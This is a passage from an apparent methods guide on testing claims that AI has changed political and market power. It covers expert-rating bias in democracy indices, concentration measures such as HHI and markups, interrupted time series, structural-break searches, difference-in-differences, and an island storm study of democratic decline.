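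Another weakness of this method is that it has no direct measure of press freedom, so it can detect a crackdown only if the crackdown affects elections. Weitzel and colleagues argue that a serious crackdown would, because it should win votes for the government. But Hungary, India and Turkey are among the countries where the observable facts look much better than V-Dem's ratings. We would expect this gap if experts were too harsh, but also if leaders had weakened everything except the elections.

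*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 334 experts, about a fifth of those who rated countries for V-Dem in 2024. Of these, 88% thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade, and 68% expected it to decline over the next one. About half, chosen at random, answered a question about the world before rating trends in their own country, and the rest answered in the opposite order. If pessimism about the world affects how experts judge a country, the first group should rate their own countries lower.

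| Average rating of the trend in the expert's country (0 = substantial decline, 1 = substantial improvement) | Own country first | World first | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

Chance could explain the difference for democracy. Oddly, the order mattered only for the restaurant question, which was included as a comparison because it has nothing to do with politics. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep their views of the world out of their judgements about democracy in their own country.

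The data don't justify much confidence in that. The two differences in the table don't differ significantly, so the survey doesn't show that gloom affects democracy ratings less than restaurant ratings. The survey had an 87% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.10, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting one of 0.05. Changing the order of questions is also a weak treatment for people who have been reading about democratic decline for years.

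Marquardt and colleagues also compared the experts' opinions with the scores they had already given. Experts who were more pessimistic about the world had lowered their country's scores slightly more since 2012. In a simulation, experts as pessimistic as the real ones produced a typical change of −0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, and equally optimistic ones produced +0.04. The researchers consider this difference minor, and it is minor for a country like Turkey. But neutral experts would produce a change about halfway between the two, close to zero, and the average change in these ratings was only −0.03. If pessimism caused the whole difference, it could account for most of the average decline. The comparison doesn't establish that it did, since evidence of real decline could have made experts more pessimistic and also led them to give lower scores.

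The dispute doesn't cast doubt on large declines in particular countries, but it leaves the size of the global decline quite uncertain. Little and Meng found that recent trends look worse when countries are weighted by population, but that this depends heavily on how experts rate India and China. In 2026 V-Dem estimated that 74% of the world's people live in autocracies, as Democracy Without Borders reports, and that figure would drop sharply if India alone were reclassified as a democracy. Someone who wants to know how AI has affected democracy will learn more from countries with large, clear changes than from a small dip in the world average.

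### Raters who expect AI to do harm

Expectations about AI are a more dangerous source of bias than general pessimism, because they lower scores most in the places where AI is thought to have had an effect. If general pessimism lowers every country's score equally, a researcher can remove that bias by comparing countries that use a lot of AI with countries that use little.

Suppose two countries both score 0.60 for democracy, and democracy changes in neither. Experts' general pessimism lowers both scores by 0.03. One country has bought facial-recognition cameras, and experts who expect surveillance to damage democracy lower its score by another 0.04. The scores are now 0.57 and 0.53. Comparing the countries cancels out the 0.03 but leaves the 0.04, which would be mistaken for an effect of AI. Adding more countries doesn't help, because the same error occurs in each country with cameras. Crises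 carry the same risk, since an expert who believed that emergency powers lead to dictatorship could have marked a country down in 2020 simply for declaring an emergency.

None of the tests of V-Dem's experts looked for this bias. A researcher could test for it by asking experts how much harm they expect from AI, then checking whether the more worried ones give lower scores than colleagues who rate the same country. Researchers could also ask experts to rate two imaginary countries that differ only in the software their police use. It also helps to ask about consequences, such as how many protesters the police arrested, rather than the technology. If a questionnaire counts surveillance cameras themselves as a violation of rights, buying them lowers a country's score by definition.

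AI may also change how experts produce the scores. According to the Australian Political Studies Association (AusPSA), V-Dem's experts don't record the facts behind their ratings. AusPSA lists a pilot project to have a language model collect referenced facts for experts to check, which would make the ratings easier to audit. But if V-Dem adopted this method, it would be changing how it rates countries just as AI was spreading. Researchers would then need ratings by both methods for the same years to tell whether a change in scores was real.

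### Shares, HHI and markups

Measures of firms' power depend less on opinion, but they can also show false trends. The simplest is the combined market share of the largest few firms, such as the top five in the grocery example. It doesn't show how much of that share each firm holds.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) takes the division into account. It squares each firm's percentage share and adds up the squares:

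HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If four firms have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the largest firm then takes 10 percentage points from the second, the top two still have 70% between them, but the HHI rises to 2,500 + 400 + 400 + 100 = 3,400. Dividing 10,000, the HHI of a monopoly, by the market's HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated, which is 3.3 in the first case and 2.9 in the second.

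American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800. The threshold was 2,500 under their 2010 guidelines, and they lowered it in 2023, as *Artificial Intelligence* notes. A market whose HHI stayed at 2,000 therefore became "highly concentrated" the year after ChatGPT's release. A chart that counted highly concentrated markets using each year's threshold would show a jump, and some readers would blame AI.

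Incomplete data can cause a similar error. Sources often combine small firms under "other", and *Artificial Intelligence* omits the square of that combined share, so its HHI figures are minimums. If a source later lists some of those firms by name, the HHI rises even though no firm has grown.

A markup measures how far a firm's price exceeds its marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. If that unit costs $10 to supply and sells for $12, the markup is 20%. De Loecker and colleagues (2020), cited in *Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that the average US markup rose from 21% in 1980 to 61%. Markups come closer than market shares to showing whether a firm can charge more than competition would allow, but firms don't publish their marginal costs, and estimating them requires strong assumptions.

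AI makes markups harder to interpret. If it cuts the marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, from $10 to $8 and the price stays at $12, the markup rises from 20% to 50% without customers paying any more. The firm may be keeping the savings because it has no serious rivals. It may also need the money to pay for the AI, which can be a large one-off investment that marginal cost doesn't include.

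### A share of which market?

Whether concentration rises or falls can depend on how the market is defined. If ten towns of equal size each have a single grocer, the HHI is 10,000 in every town but 1,000 nationally, where each grocer has 10% of sales. If a chain then opens a shop in every town and takes half the sales in each, the HHI in each town falls to 5,000. The national HHI rises to 2,750, because the chain now has half of national sales and the ten grocers have 5% each.

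Shoppers now have another choice, so the chain's arrival reduced the local grocer's power over them. But a farmer who sells to grocers all over the country now faces a much more powerful buyer. Whether to use the local or national HHI therefore depends on whose power the claim is about, and over whom. Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in the United States, where concentration rose nationally and fell locally between 1990 and 2014.

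Broad product categories can mislead in the same way, because they group firms that don't compete. *Artificial Intelligence* cites Grullon and colleagues (2019), who found that more than three-quarters of American industries had become more concentrated after the late 1990s. It also cites Benkard and colleagues (2026), who defined markets narrowly, much as competition authorities do, and found that the median HHI fell between 1994 and 2019. Anyone who blames AI for rising concentration has to explain which of these trends they think it changed.

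The AI model market can look fragmented or highly concentrated, depending on whether the claim concerns firms or countries. *Artificial Intelligence* gives an HHI of about 490 for 2025 based on how many leading models each developer released. Based on use, it is about 1,150, but that figure covers only OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests to different companies' models, so it leaves out people who use a chatbot directly. When developers are grouped by country, the HHI rises from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026. The 2026 figure is provisional because it rests on 23 models released by July, compared with 164 in 2025.

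### When concentration is not market power

Market power is a firm's ability to keep its prices above the level that competition would allow. A high or rising HHI doesn't prove that firms have market power or are gaining it. A grocery chain that uses AI to waste less food, cut its prices and win customers could increase the HHI as much as one that buys its rivals and raises prices. The economist Carl Shapiro argued in 2019, and *Artificial Intelligence* repeats, that what matters is why concentration rose, which only a study of the particular market can show.

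The first chain may still do harm by raising its prices or dictating terms to its suppliers once its rivals have closed. So a researcher should follow prices, markups and the entry of new competitors for several years after market shares change.

Prices also don't measure the power to cut off supply. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips. Gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that even a steep price rise hardly matters to the buyer, but an export ban like the one China imposed on the United States in 2024 does. A useful measure of this power would be how long buyers could manage without the supplier.

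### An index of power in AI

Researchers proposed an AI Power Disparity Index in 2025 to track power more directly. It would initially cover technology companies, governments, universities and civil society, including the general public. For each pair of groups, it would describe the resources one has, how it can use them to influence the other, which of the other's actions it can affect, and how much more or less likely it can make them. It would also record what one group gives up to exert influence and what the other would lose by refusing.

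The framework has not yet produced any scores. Under the proposal, a panel of experts from all four groups would choose the indicators through the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and answer again until their views settle. This stops famous or forceful members from dominating. It doesn't remove a bias that the whole panel shares, and experts who join a panel to measure how AI is shifting power may well all expect to find that it is.

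The index would also start too late to answer the main question. If its first edition appeared in 2027 and technology companies gained power over governments in each of the next five years, the index couldn't show whether they had been gaining it at the same speed since 2005. Researchers could ask experts to score earlier years too, as V-Dem does when it has new recruits rate selected dates back to 1900. But experts who score 2005 today know which companies went on to lead in AI, and that may affect how powerful they think those companies were. Court records, lobbying reports and market shares from the time are safer evidence. The index would be more useful for studying later changes, such as a new law or a new generation of AI agents, because it would include scores from before they arrived.

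### A checklist

A researcher should settle the following points in writing before looking at any results.

1. Choose a measure that would move if the claim were true.
2. Make sure the data begin well before the date on which AI is supposed to have started to matter.
3. List every change in raters, questions, thresholds and data sources, with its date, and use a single release of the data.
4. Check whether the measure counts the use of AI as a loss of freedom or a gain in power by definition, and whether raters knew which countries or firms used it.
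5. Fix the boundaries of the market, or decide whether to count countries equally or by population.
6. Decide how large a change has to be, given the measure's margin of error, before it needs an explanation.
7. Pick a second measure that is likely to have different errors, and decide what to conclude if the two disagree.

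## Projecting the earlier trend and looking for a break

The simplest way to estimate what would have happened without AI is to take a reliable measure of concentration and assume it would have stayed on its earlier path. An interrupted time series analysis extends that path past the date of an event and measures how far the actual figures depart from it. Public health researchers often use this method when a law affects a whole population at once, because there is no unaffected group to compare with.

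*Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) explains the method using Italy's ban on smoking in public places and 59 months of hospital admissions for heart attacks and similar emergencies. Before looking at the outcome, the researcher takes a date from outside the data, in this case 10 January 2005, when the ban took effect, and decides whether to expect a sudden change in level, a change in slope, or both, perhaps after a delay. The Italian study assumed a sudden drop, because the short-term heart risk from secondhand smoke fades quickly. The researcher then fits the trend before the ban, projects it forward and measures how far later admissions depart from it. Admissions after the ban were about 11% lower than the earlier trend implied.

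A single regression equation does the fitting and the comparison:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁T + β₂Xₜ + β₃(T − T₀)Xₜ

Yₜ is the outcome, T is the time since the data begin, and T₀ is the time of the event. Xₜ is 0 before the event and 1 after it.

| Coefficient | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β₀ | The level at the start of the data |
| β₁ | The change per month or year before the event |
| β₂ | The sudden change in level at the event |
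| β₃ | The change in slope after the event |

The first two terms, β₀ + β₁T, give the projected path. The other two give the departure from it.

Suppose a country's democracy score falls by 0.01 a year, from 0.60 in 2010 to 0.50 in 2020. An event happens at the end of 2020, and by 2024 the score is 0.44. With β₀ = 0.60 and β₁ = −0.01, the projected score for 2024 is 0.60 − (14 × 0.01) = 0.46. The actual score is 0.02 lower, so we would attribute a drop of 0.02 to the event. If we only compared the scores before and after the event, we would attribute the whole 0.06 lost since 2020 to it.

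The score could have fallen by that 0.02 in different ways. It might have dropped by an extra 0.02 in 2021 and then gone back to its old pace, so that β₂ is −0.02 and β₃ is zero. Or the yearly fall might have increased to 0.015, so that β₂ is zero and β₃ is −0.005. Both paths reach the same score in 2024, but if they continue to 2030, the event will have lowered the score by 0.02 on the first path and 0.05 on the second.

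The equation above is the corrected one. The 2016 tutorial multiplied β₃ by T instead of (T − T₀), and Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) acknowledge in their corrigendum that this could mislead people about the coefficients. In the old equation, β₂ is the gap between the two lines at the start of the data, not at the event. If the fall sped up to 0.015 a year, β₂ would be +0.05, and a careless reader would conclude that the event had suddenly made the country more democratic.

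Even the corrected equation can mislead when the data are yearly. nickchk's blog post *Textbooks (Including Mine) Are a Little Wrong about Interrupted Time Series* simulates a 10-point jump in unemployment between March and April 2020. The model's predictions for the two months differed by 10.0, but the level coefficient was 10.7 because the regression extends the steep later curve back to March, before that curve's data begin. This error can be larger when the periods are longer and the slope is steeper. It's safer to report the gap between the two paths in a named year, such as 0.02 in 2024.

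### When the earlier trend is curved

The estimate of 0.02 depends on the assumption that the earlier decline was linear, but the scores in 2010, 2020 and 2024 are also compatible with a nonlinear one.

| Path from 2010 to 2020 | Projected score for 2024 | Left for the event |
|---|---|---|
| Steady fall of 0.01 a year | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Fast fall at first, level by 2020 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Slow fall at first, reaching 0.015 a year by 2020 | 0.44 | 0 |

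The event's apparent effect is three times as large if the decline had already levelled off, but there may be no effect at all if the decline had been speeding up.

The assumed shape of the earlier trend changed the result of a large American study of smoking bans. *Comprehensive smoking bans and acute myocardial infarction among Medicare enrollees* (Barr, Diez and colleagues, 2012) followed heart attack admissions among about six million older people in 387 counties. Admissions were already falling before the bans. When the researchers assumed that this decline was a straight line, the bans appeared to reduce admissions significantly over the next twelve months, but the effect shrank to nearly zero when they let the trend curve. *The effects of smoke-free legislation on acute myocardial infarction*, a review that pooled studies of such bans, acknowledges that most of those studies had not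 considered a curved trend.

A curve isn't always the better choice, though. If a researcher fits a flexible enough curve to the whole period, it will bend to follow the years after the event, and a real effect that builds up slowly will look like part of the trend. Many of AI's supposed effects on power would build up slowly. One check is to pretend that the event happened earlier. A researcher could fit several curves to the scores from 2010 to 2015, project each to 2020, and see which came closest to the actual scores. If several do about equally well, the researcher should report the range of effects they imply, which in the invented example could run from 0 to 0.06.

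### Searching for the date of a break

AI has no equivalent of 10 January 2005, so researchers may want to estimate the date from the data. Econometricians call a change in a series' level, slope or relationship to another variable a structural break. To test for a break at a known date, they compare a model whose coefficients stay constant with one whose coefficients change on that date. The more the change improves the fit, the larger the F-statistic.

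If the date is unknown, researchers can try every date in turn and keep the largest test statistic, as Richard Quandt suggested in 1960. Donald Andrews made the theory general in 1993, and Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended it in 1998 to series with several breaks (Casini and Perron, *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, 2018). In one version of the Bai–Perron method, researchers test for a single break, split the series there if the test is positive, and then look for another break within each part. They stop when no further break improves the fit enough.

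The largest of many statistics will often be large by chance. If someone ran 20 independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one would be 64%. Tests of neighbouring years share most of their data, so the real risk is lower, but still well above 5%.

Searching every year for a break therefore requires a higher threshold than testing a year chosen in advance. *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (Ditzen, Karavias and Westerlund, 2021) gives a threshold of 8.58 for a single break in one coefficient when the date is unknown, and about 4 when it is fixed in advance. A statistic of 6 would be good evidence of a break in 2022 if the researcher had chosen that year beforehand, but not if they had found it by trying every year. False breaks appear when someone notices a bend in a chart and then tests that year against the lower threshold.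 In *Is U.S. Agricultural Productivity Growth Slowing?*, Ball, Schimmelpfennig and Wang warn that such a test can "indicate a break when none in fact exists".

Finding a real break doesn't identify its cause. Ditzen and colleagues applied the method to weekly Covid-19 cases and deaths in the United States and found two breaks, in May 2020 and March 2021. Each additional 1,000 reported cases was associated with about 59 deaths before the first break, 14 between the two and 6 after the second. The first fall was probably due largely to better testing, which found milder cases. Ditzen and colleagues attribute the second partly to vaccines, but vaccination had started in December 2020, three months before the break. The number of breaks also depended on the model. They found only one when they let the baseline number of deaths change as well, and four when they used figures for separate states.

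Breaks are also hard to find because a measure of power is usually close to its value the year before, so a chance change can persist and look like a new trend. Casini and Perron caution that break tests can give distorted results when errors carry over strongly from one period to the next. In the extreme case, a series that moves up or down at random from its last value each year will produce long slopes and sharp turns by chance. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, counts tests that distinguish this kind of series from one with a broken trend among the field's three major innovations of the previous fifteen years.

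The most serious limitation for studying AI is that these methods can't search for breaks near the ends of a series, because they need enough data on both sides of a break to fit a model. The usual setting excludes 15% of the series at each end. With yearly scores from 1975 to 2025, the search can't detect a break after about 2017. Ditzen and colleagues provide thresholds for exclusions as small as 5%, which would move the limit to about 2022 but can leave only three scores for estimating the trend after the break. So if the standard search finds no break in these data after ChatGPT's release, that isn't evidence that nothing changed.

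A positive result also doesn't show that the change was sudden. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) describes tests designed for gradual change that also react to abrupt breaks. A positive result from one of these tests therefore can't distinguish a technology that spread over ten years from a law that passed in a day.

### When democracy began to decline

*Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's yearly report (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), shows how much we can learn from dates alone. It averages the Liberal Democracy Index across countries in several ways.

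| How the world average counts countries | Peak | Fall from the peak by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% |
| By population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% |
| By size of economy | 0.60 in 2000 | Over 36% |

They also count autocratizing countries, those where democracy has declined substantially, whatever its starting point. There were 12 in 2005, a record 50 in 2021 and 44 in 2025.

These dates show that chatbots and AI agents did not start the decline. ChatGPT appeared ten years after the latest of the three peaks and 22 years after the earliest. Even the average that counts countries equally, which has fallen least, has been below its peak by more than the margin of error since 2020.

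If AI is dated from the rise of deep learning, its start matches the 2012 peak, but this is probably a coincidence. The number of democratizing countries had been falling since 1992, and the number of autocratizing ones had been growing since around the turn of the century. In 2012 the second number overtook the first. Deep learning was still mostly a research subject then, and one of its early political uses was facial recognition in China, which already had very little democracy to lose. The peaks in 2000 and 2003 came too early for deep learning to have caused them.

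When democracy scores are weighted by the size of economies, their average can peak and then fall without any country becoming less democratic. If a democracy scoring 0.8 and an autocracy scoring 0.1 have equal economies, their average is 0.45. If the autocracy's economy grows to twice the size of the democracy's, the average drops to 0.33. China's growth since 2000 may therefore explain part of the decline. That growth shifts power between states, which is different from rulers gaining power over their citizens.

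AI could still have sped up the decline after it began, and the fall from 50 autocratizing countries to 44 is poor evidence against that. V-Dem lists a country only when yearly falls of more than 0.01 in its electoral score add up to more than 0.1, and then dates the decline back to its beginning. A country whose score fell by 0.03 in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025 would have lost 0.09 and would not be listed. Another such fall in 2026 would add it, with a starting date of 2023. Later editions may therefore raise the recent counts, as the 2026 edition did for 2021. Countries also leave the list when their decline ends, and Nord and colleagues point out that in Russia and Turkey it ended because the rulers had established stable autocracies.

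AI could also have kept an old decline going after its original causes weakened. The score would then stay on its projected path, as in the example where mergers stopped just as AI began to drive the decline, and an interrupted time series would show no effect.

To find out whether an old trend has a new cause, researchers have to study how rulers are gaining power as well as how fast. Government censorship of the media worsened in 44 countries between 2015 and 2025, according to Nord and colleagues. Officials in some of these countries may have withdrawn licences and threatened editors, as they could have in 1995, while others may now use software to remove posts from a volume too large for human censors to read. Both methods could produce the same democracy scores, so the evidence has to come from procurement records, leaked instructions, or tests of what people can post.

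### Short records, early reactions and other events

An interrupted time series analysis needs a long record, preferably with the event near the middle. Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, simulated series of 10 to 100 periods. The method could detect only large effects when the series was short, when errors carried over from one period to the next, or when the event came far from the midpoint. The latest event he tried came two-thirds of the way through the series, whereas ChatGPT's release comes about 94% of the way through V-Dem's scores for 1975 to 2025.

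Adding older data doesn't solve this. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise against including early years in which the trend was different. A straight line through V-Dem's country averages from 1975 to 2022 would slope upwards, because democracy spread for most of that time. Anyone who projected that line past 2022 would attribute the shortfall to whatever happened that year, even though the expansion had ended a decade earlier. Monthly data, such as arrests at protests or a firm's sales, are more useful, though twelve figures a year contain less information than they seem to if each is close to the one before.

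People may also react before the event. If a cloud company expects demand for AI to rise and buys up scarce chips in 2021, its market share may grow before any chatbot is on sale. A researcher who dates AI's effect from late 2022 will treat that growth as part of the earlier trend, project it forward, and underestimate the effect. The fitted period should end before anyone had reason to act in anticipation. For AI, that date may be impossible to identify, since investors and governments have been acting on expectations about it for years.

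Effects that arrive late cause the opposite problem. The Italian study worked because heart attacks respond quickly to smoke. It couldn't have used lung cancer, which takes many years to develop. For slow effects like this, Lopez Bernal and colleagues suggest measuring something earlier in the causal chain, such as how many people smoke. For surveillance, that might be how often the police identify protesters from video, which could change within months, long before a change in who governs. Trying several delays and keeping the one that fits best would be another way of searching the data for a break.

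Something else may also have happened at the same time. In Italy, hospitals had been introducing a new blood test for heart attacks since 2000, which could have changed the number they recorded. The year of ChatGPT's release also brought Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and a steep rise in interest rates, which can hurt small firms that depend on borrowing. A break in 2022 would be consistent with any of these three events. Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend looking for places the event didn't reach, places it reached at different times, or cases in which someone later withdrew the measure. A city that banned police facial recognition after years of using it would offer the last kind of test, provided that officials hadn't already used it to break up the opposition.

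Finally, the earlier trend might have ended by itself. A democracy score can't go below zero, and a firm can't have more than 100% of a market. If a ruler has already closed the independent newspapers and jailed the main opponents, the yearly decline will slow because little democracy remains. Suppose a score falls by 0.05 a year to 0.15, the police then install AI surveillance, and four years later the score is 0.10. A straight line projects an impossible score of −0.05, and comparing the actual score with it would imply that the surveillance made the score 0.15 higher.

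## Comparing more exposed countries with less exposed ones

Projecting a country's earlier trend can't separate an event's effect from the effects of anything else that happened at the same time. But if those other changes also reached countries that the event missed, these countries show how much the changes mattered. A difference-in-differences study uses them by subtracting one change from another:

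Effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

Suppose some governments bought AI surveillance systems in 2021 and others didn't. The scores below are invented.

| Average democracy score | 2020 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that bought the systems | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Countries that did not | 0.70 | 0.64 | −0.06 |

The estimated effect is −0.10 − (−0.06) = −0.04. The buyers were less democratic to begin with, but that doesn't affect the estimate, which compares only changes. A worldwide decline that began before 2021 doesn't affect it either, as long as it lowered both groups' scores by the same amount.

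This condition, called the parallel trends assumption, is that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. Here it means that the buyers would have fallen to 0.54 without the systems. Nobody can check this directly, because those countries did buy them. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the method with a randomised trial, where chance makes the groups comparable. Governments usually choose their policies, so nothing guarantees that the trends would have been parallel.

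The assumption also depends on the units. If the buyers would have fallen by the same percentage as the other countries, instead of the same number of points, they would have reached 0.549, and the effect would be −0.049.

The way a study averages its units can matter even more. Baker and colleagues compare American counties in 2013 and 2014, when many states extended Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, to more adults. If every county counts equally, death rates rose by about nine per 100,000 adults both in states that extended the programme and in those that didn't, so the extension seems to have had no effect. If counties are weighted by population, the rate rose by 3.7 in the states that extended it and by 6.3 elsewhere, which suggests 2.6 fewer deaths per 100,000. The first method measures the effect in the average county and the second the effect on the average adult. A study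 of AI and democracy must likewise choose between the average country and the average citizen.

### Following many countries over many years

Most studies replace the four averages with a regression:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + φₜ + δDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Yᵢₜ is the score of country i in year t. Dᵢₜ is 1 if the event has reached that country by then and 0 if it hasn't, and δ is the event's effect on the score. The country fixed effect, αᵢ, absorbs the influence of a country's permanent features, such as its location. The year fixed effect, φₜ, absorbs anything that changes every country's score equally in a given year, such as a global recession. εᵢₜ is the part of the score that the other terms don't explain.

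*Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence* (Abadie, Angrist and colleagues, 2025) applies this equation to American laws that let one spouse obtain a divorce without the other's consent. Divorces rose from around three per 1,000 people in the late 1960s to over five by 1980, while many states were passing such laws. But divorces also rose in states that kept the old rules, so the national increase alone doesn't show that the laws caused it. The estimated effect of the laws was −0.22 divorces per 1,000 people, small enough to be due to chance.

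The effect behind that single figure changed over time. An event-study plot shows a separate estimate for each year before and after the event, usually relative to the year just before it. In the divorce study, the laws seem to have added about 0.3 divorces per 1,000 in the first seven years, but eventually reduced the rate by about 0.4. Abadie and colleagues suggest that couples whom the old rules had kept together separated first, and the rate then settled at a lower level. The plot can also be used to check for parallel trends. Unless people acted in anticipation, a law can't have had an effect before it passed, so the estimates for earlier years should be close to zero. If they slope up or down, the two groups of states were already diverging.

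When groups are diverging, researchers can give each country its own straight-line trend by adding a term ρᵢt to the equation. This combines the comparison between countries with the projection that an interrupted time series makes for a single country. It removes any steady difference in trends, but it can also remove part of a real effect. Suppose a country's score is flat for ten years and then falls by 0.01 a year for ten years because of AI. A straight line through all twenty years slopes downwards, so the country's estimated trend will include some of AI's effect.

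Another response is to build a better comparison, called a synthetic control. This is a weighted average of unexposed countries, with weights chosen so that it matches the exposed country's path before the event. *Beyond Parallel Trends* (2025) cites a well-known example, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller's 2010 study of California's tobacco control programme. In the invented scores below, the exposed country bought its surveillance system in 2021.

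| Democracy score | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed country | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Country B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Country C | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Half B, half C | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

An equal mix of B and C follows the exposed country's path exactly until 2020, although neither resembles it alone. The mix then falls to 0.49, so the estimated effect is −0.04. A good match over ten or twenty years is more convincing than one over three years, because it is less likely to happen by chance. The method works poorly for extreme cases, because an average can't be higher than its highest member. For example, no mix of other countries would match the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity.

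### Storms and island governments

Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu (2022), in *Storm Autocracies*, used difference-in-differences to test whether storms make governments less democratic. They studied island countries because a storm can cross most of a small island, whereas even Hurricane Katrina had no significant effect on national politics in the United States. Storms are also close to a natural experiment, because even a government that knows its region is stormy can't choose or predict how many storms will strike next year or how strong they will be.

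Their data cover 47 island countries from 1950 to 2020. Storms struck 35 of them at least once and missed the other 12, which include Iceland and Singapore. The main analysis leaves out very large islands, such as Australia, and very small ones. It uses 1,122 yearly records, about as many as 16 countries with complete records would have.

The outcome is Polity2, a democracy score from −10 to 10. The equation includes country and year fixed effects and a separate linear trend for each country. The country trends account for any steady decline in democracy already under way on an island, and the year effects account for any rise or decline that all the islands shared equally. The remaining variation shows whether an island's score falls further than expected in the year after a storm.

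The equation also controls for income per person and openness to trade in the year of the storm. A storm can reduce income, so controlling for it might have removed part of the effect, but leaving out this control hardly changes the result.

Rahman and colleagues measured storms in two ways. The first was a disaster database, which counts a storm as severe if, for example, it killed at least ten people or the government declared a state of emergency. If a ruler used a minor storm as a pretext for emergency powers, the database could therefore show a severe storm followed by a loss of democracy. The second measure avoids this problem because it is an index of physical strength, based on wind speed, air pressure, the number of storms and the distance they travelled over land.

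After a year with a severe storm, an island's score was 0.69 points lower than expected. Based on the index, an average storm year lowered it by 0.85 points. The study reports this as 4.25%, which is a percentage of the 20-point scale, not of a country's score. The text gives the index result as significant at the 1% level, but the evidence is weaker than that. A table in the same study gives a p-value of 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce an estimate at least this large about 3% of the time.

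Several checks support the finding. Scores showed almost no trend in the years before a storm and fell visibly afterwards. A storm shouldn't affect democracy ten years before it happens, and when Rahman and colleagues moved each storm by ten years to test this, the effect disappeared. It also disappeared when they assigned storms to countries and years at random, and 1,000 repeats of this rarely produced an effect as large as the real one. The main results also held when they dropped the storm-free islands and compared stormy and calm years in the same countries.

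They then looked for the effect in other countries. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Change in Polity2 the next year | After a severe storm | Per unit of the storm index |
|---|---|---|
| Islands | −0.69 (−1.14 to −0.24) | −0.63 (−1.19 to −0.06) |
| Countries with coasts and land borders | 0.00 (−0.40 to 0.40) | −0.28 (−1.15 to 0.59) |
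| Landlocked countries | 0.40 (−0.37 to 1.16) | 0.49 (−0.79 to 1.76) |

Rahman and colleagues expected this failure because a storm usually affects only part of a larger country. The results for severe storms support their explanation, since the ranges for the other two groups exclude an effect as large as the one on islands. The storm index is less informative because its range for coastal countries includes both zero and the full island effect. If the effect exists only on islands, we can't infer much from it about how a crisis would affect politics in Brazil or Poland.

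There is some evidence that disasters in quick succession have an effect elsewhere. *Climate Change, Political Conflict, and Democratic Resilience* (Beacham, Hafner-Burton and Schneider, 2024) studied almost 100 democracies from 1970 to 2021 and found that repeated climate shocks made democratic decline more likely, especially where governments had little capacity to respond. This doesn't contradict the storm study, which looked for the effect of storms in a single year. A country may cope with one flood but not with several disasters within a few years.

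#### Relief in exchange for control

Rahman and colleagues explain their result with a simple game. After a storm, the government decides whether to provide relief and whether to rule more harshly. Citizens then decide whether to revolt. They will revolt if they get no relief, and an autocratic government can put down a revolt more easily than a democratic one. The government does best by providing relief and ruling more harshly, and the citizens do best by accepting both.

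Their example is Rafael Trujillo, who had been president of the Dominican Republic for three and a half weeks when a hurricane killed 2,000 people in 1930. Congress suspended constitutional guarantees and let him do whatever the emergency required. He organised relief quickly, and by 1934 he had silenced the opposition or driven it underground. But he was already in power when the hurricane struck and might have become a dictator without it, so the case illustrates the theory without testing it.

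The statistical evidence for the bargain is weaker than the evidence that storms weaken democracy. Political rights worsened after severe storms, but coups and elections didn't become more common. The storm effect on Polity2 disappeared when political rights were added to the equation, which the study treats as a sign that storms act through repression. But political rights are a large part of what a democracy score measures, so adding them would remove the estimated effect of almost any cause of democratic decline.

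Foreign disaster aid also rose in storm years, and political rights were weaker when aid was higher. That fits the idea that aid pays for the bargain. However, worse storms attract more aid, so the storms could explain both the higher aid and the weaker rights. The study also doesn't directly measure whether governments feared a revolt, or whether citizens accepted repression because they were getting help.

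#### What could still be wrong with the storm study

The country trends are straight lines, but an island's politics may not follow one. A colony that became independent in the 1960s, held free elections for a decade and then had a coup would depart from its line for reasons unrelated to the weather. Because storms strike at random, such departures should cancel out in a large sample, but this sample is small, and one hurricane can strike several neighbouring islands at once.

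The effects of successive storms also overlap. Rahman and colleagues found that a storm's effect lasts six or seven years, so an island struck in 2000 and 2004 is still affected by the first storm in 2003, which counts as a calm year in the data. They partly address this by including several earlier years of storms in one equation. By that estimate, a single severe storm lowers the score by about 0.3 points a year on average, which adds up to about 2.1 points over seven years. An island that has a severe storm every year could end up with a score 2.1 points lower, because the effects of the storms accumulate.

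### When the earlier trends were not parallel

Political events are rarely as random as storms, so researchers who study them often rely on a pre-trend test, which checks whether the two groups were already diverging before the event. If the test finds no significant difference, they treat the trends as parallel.

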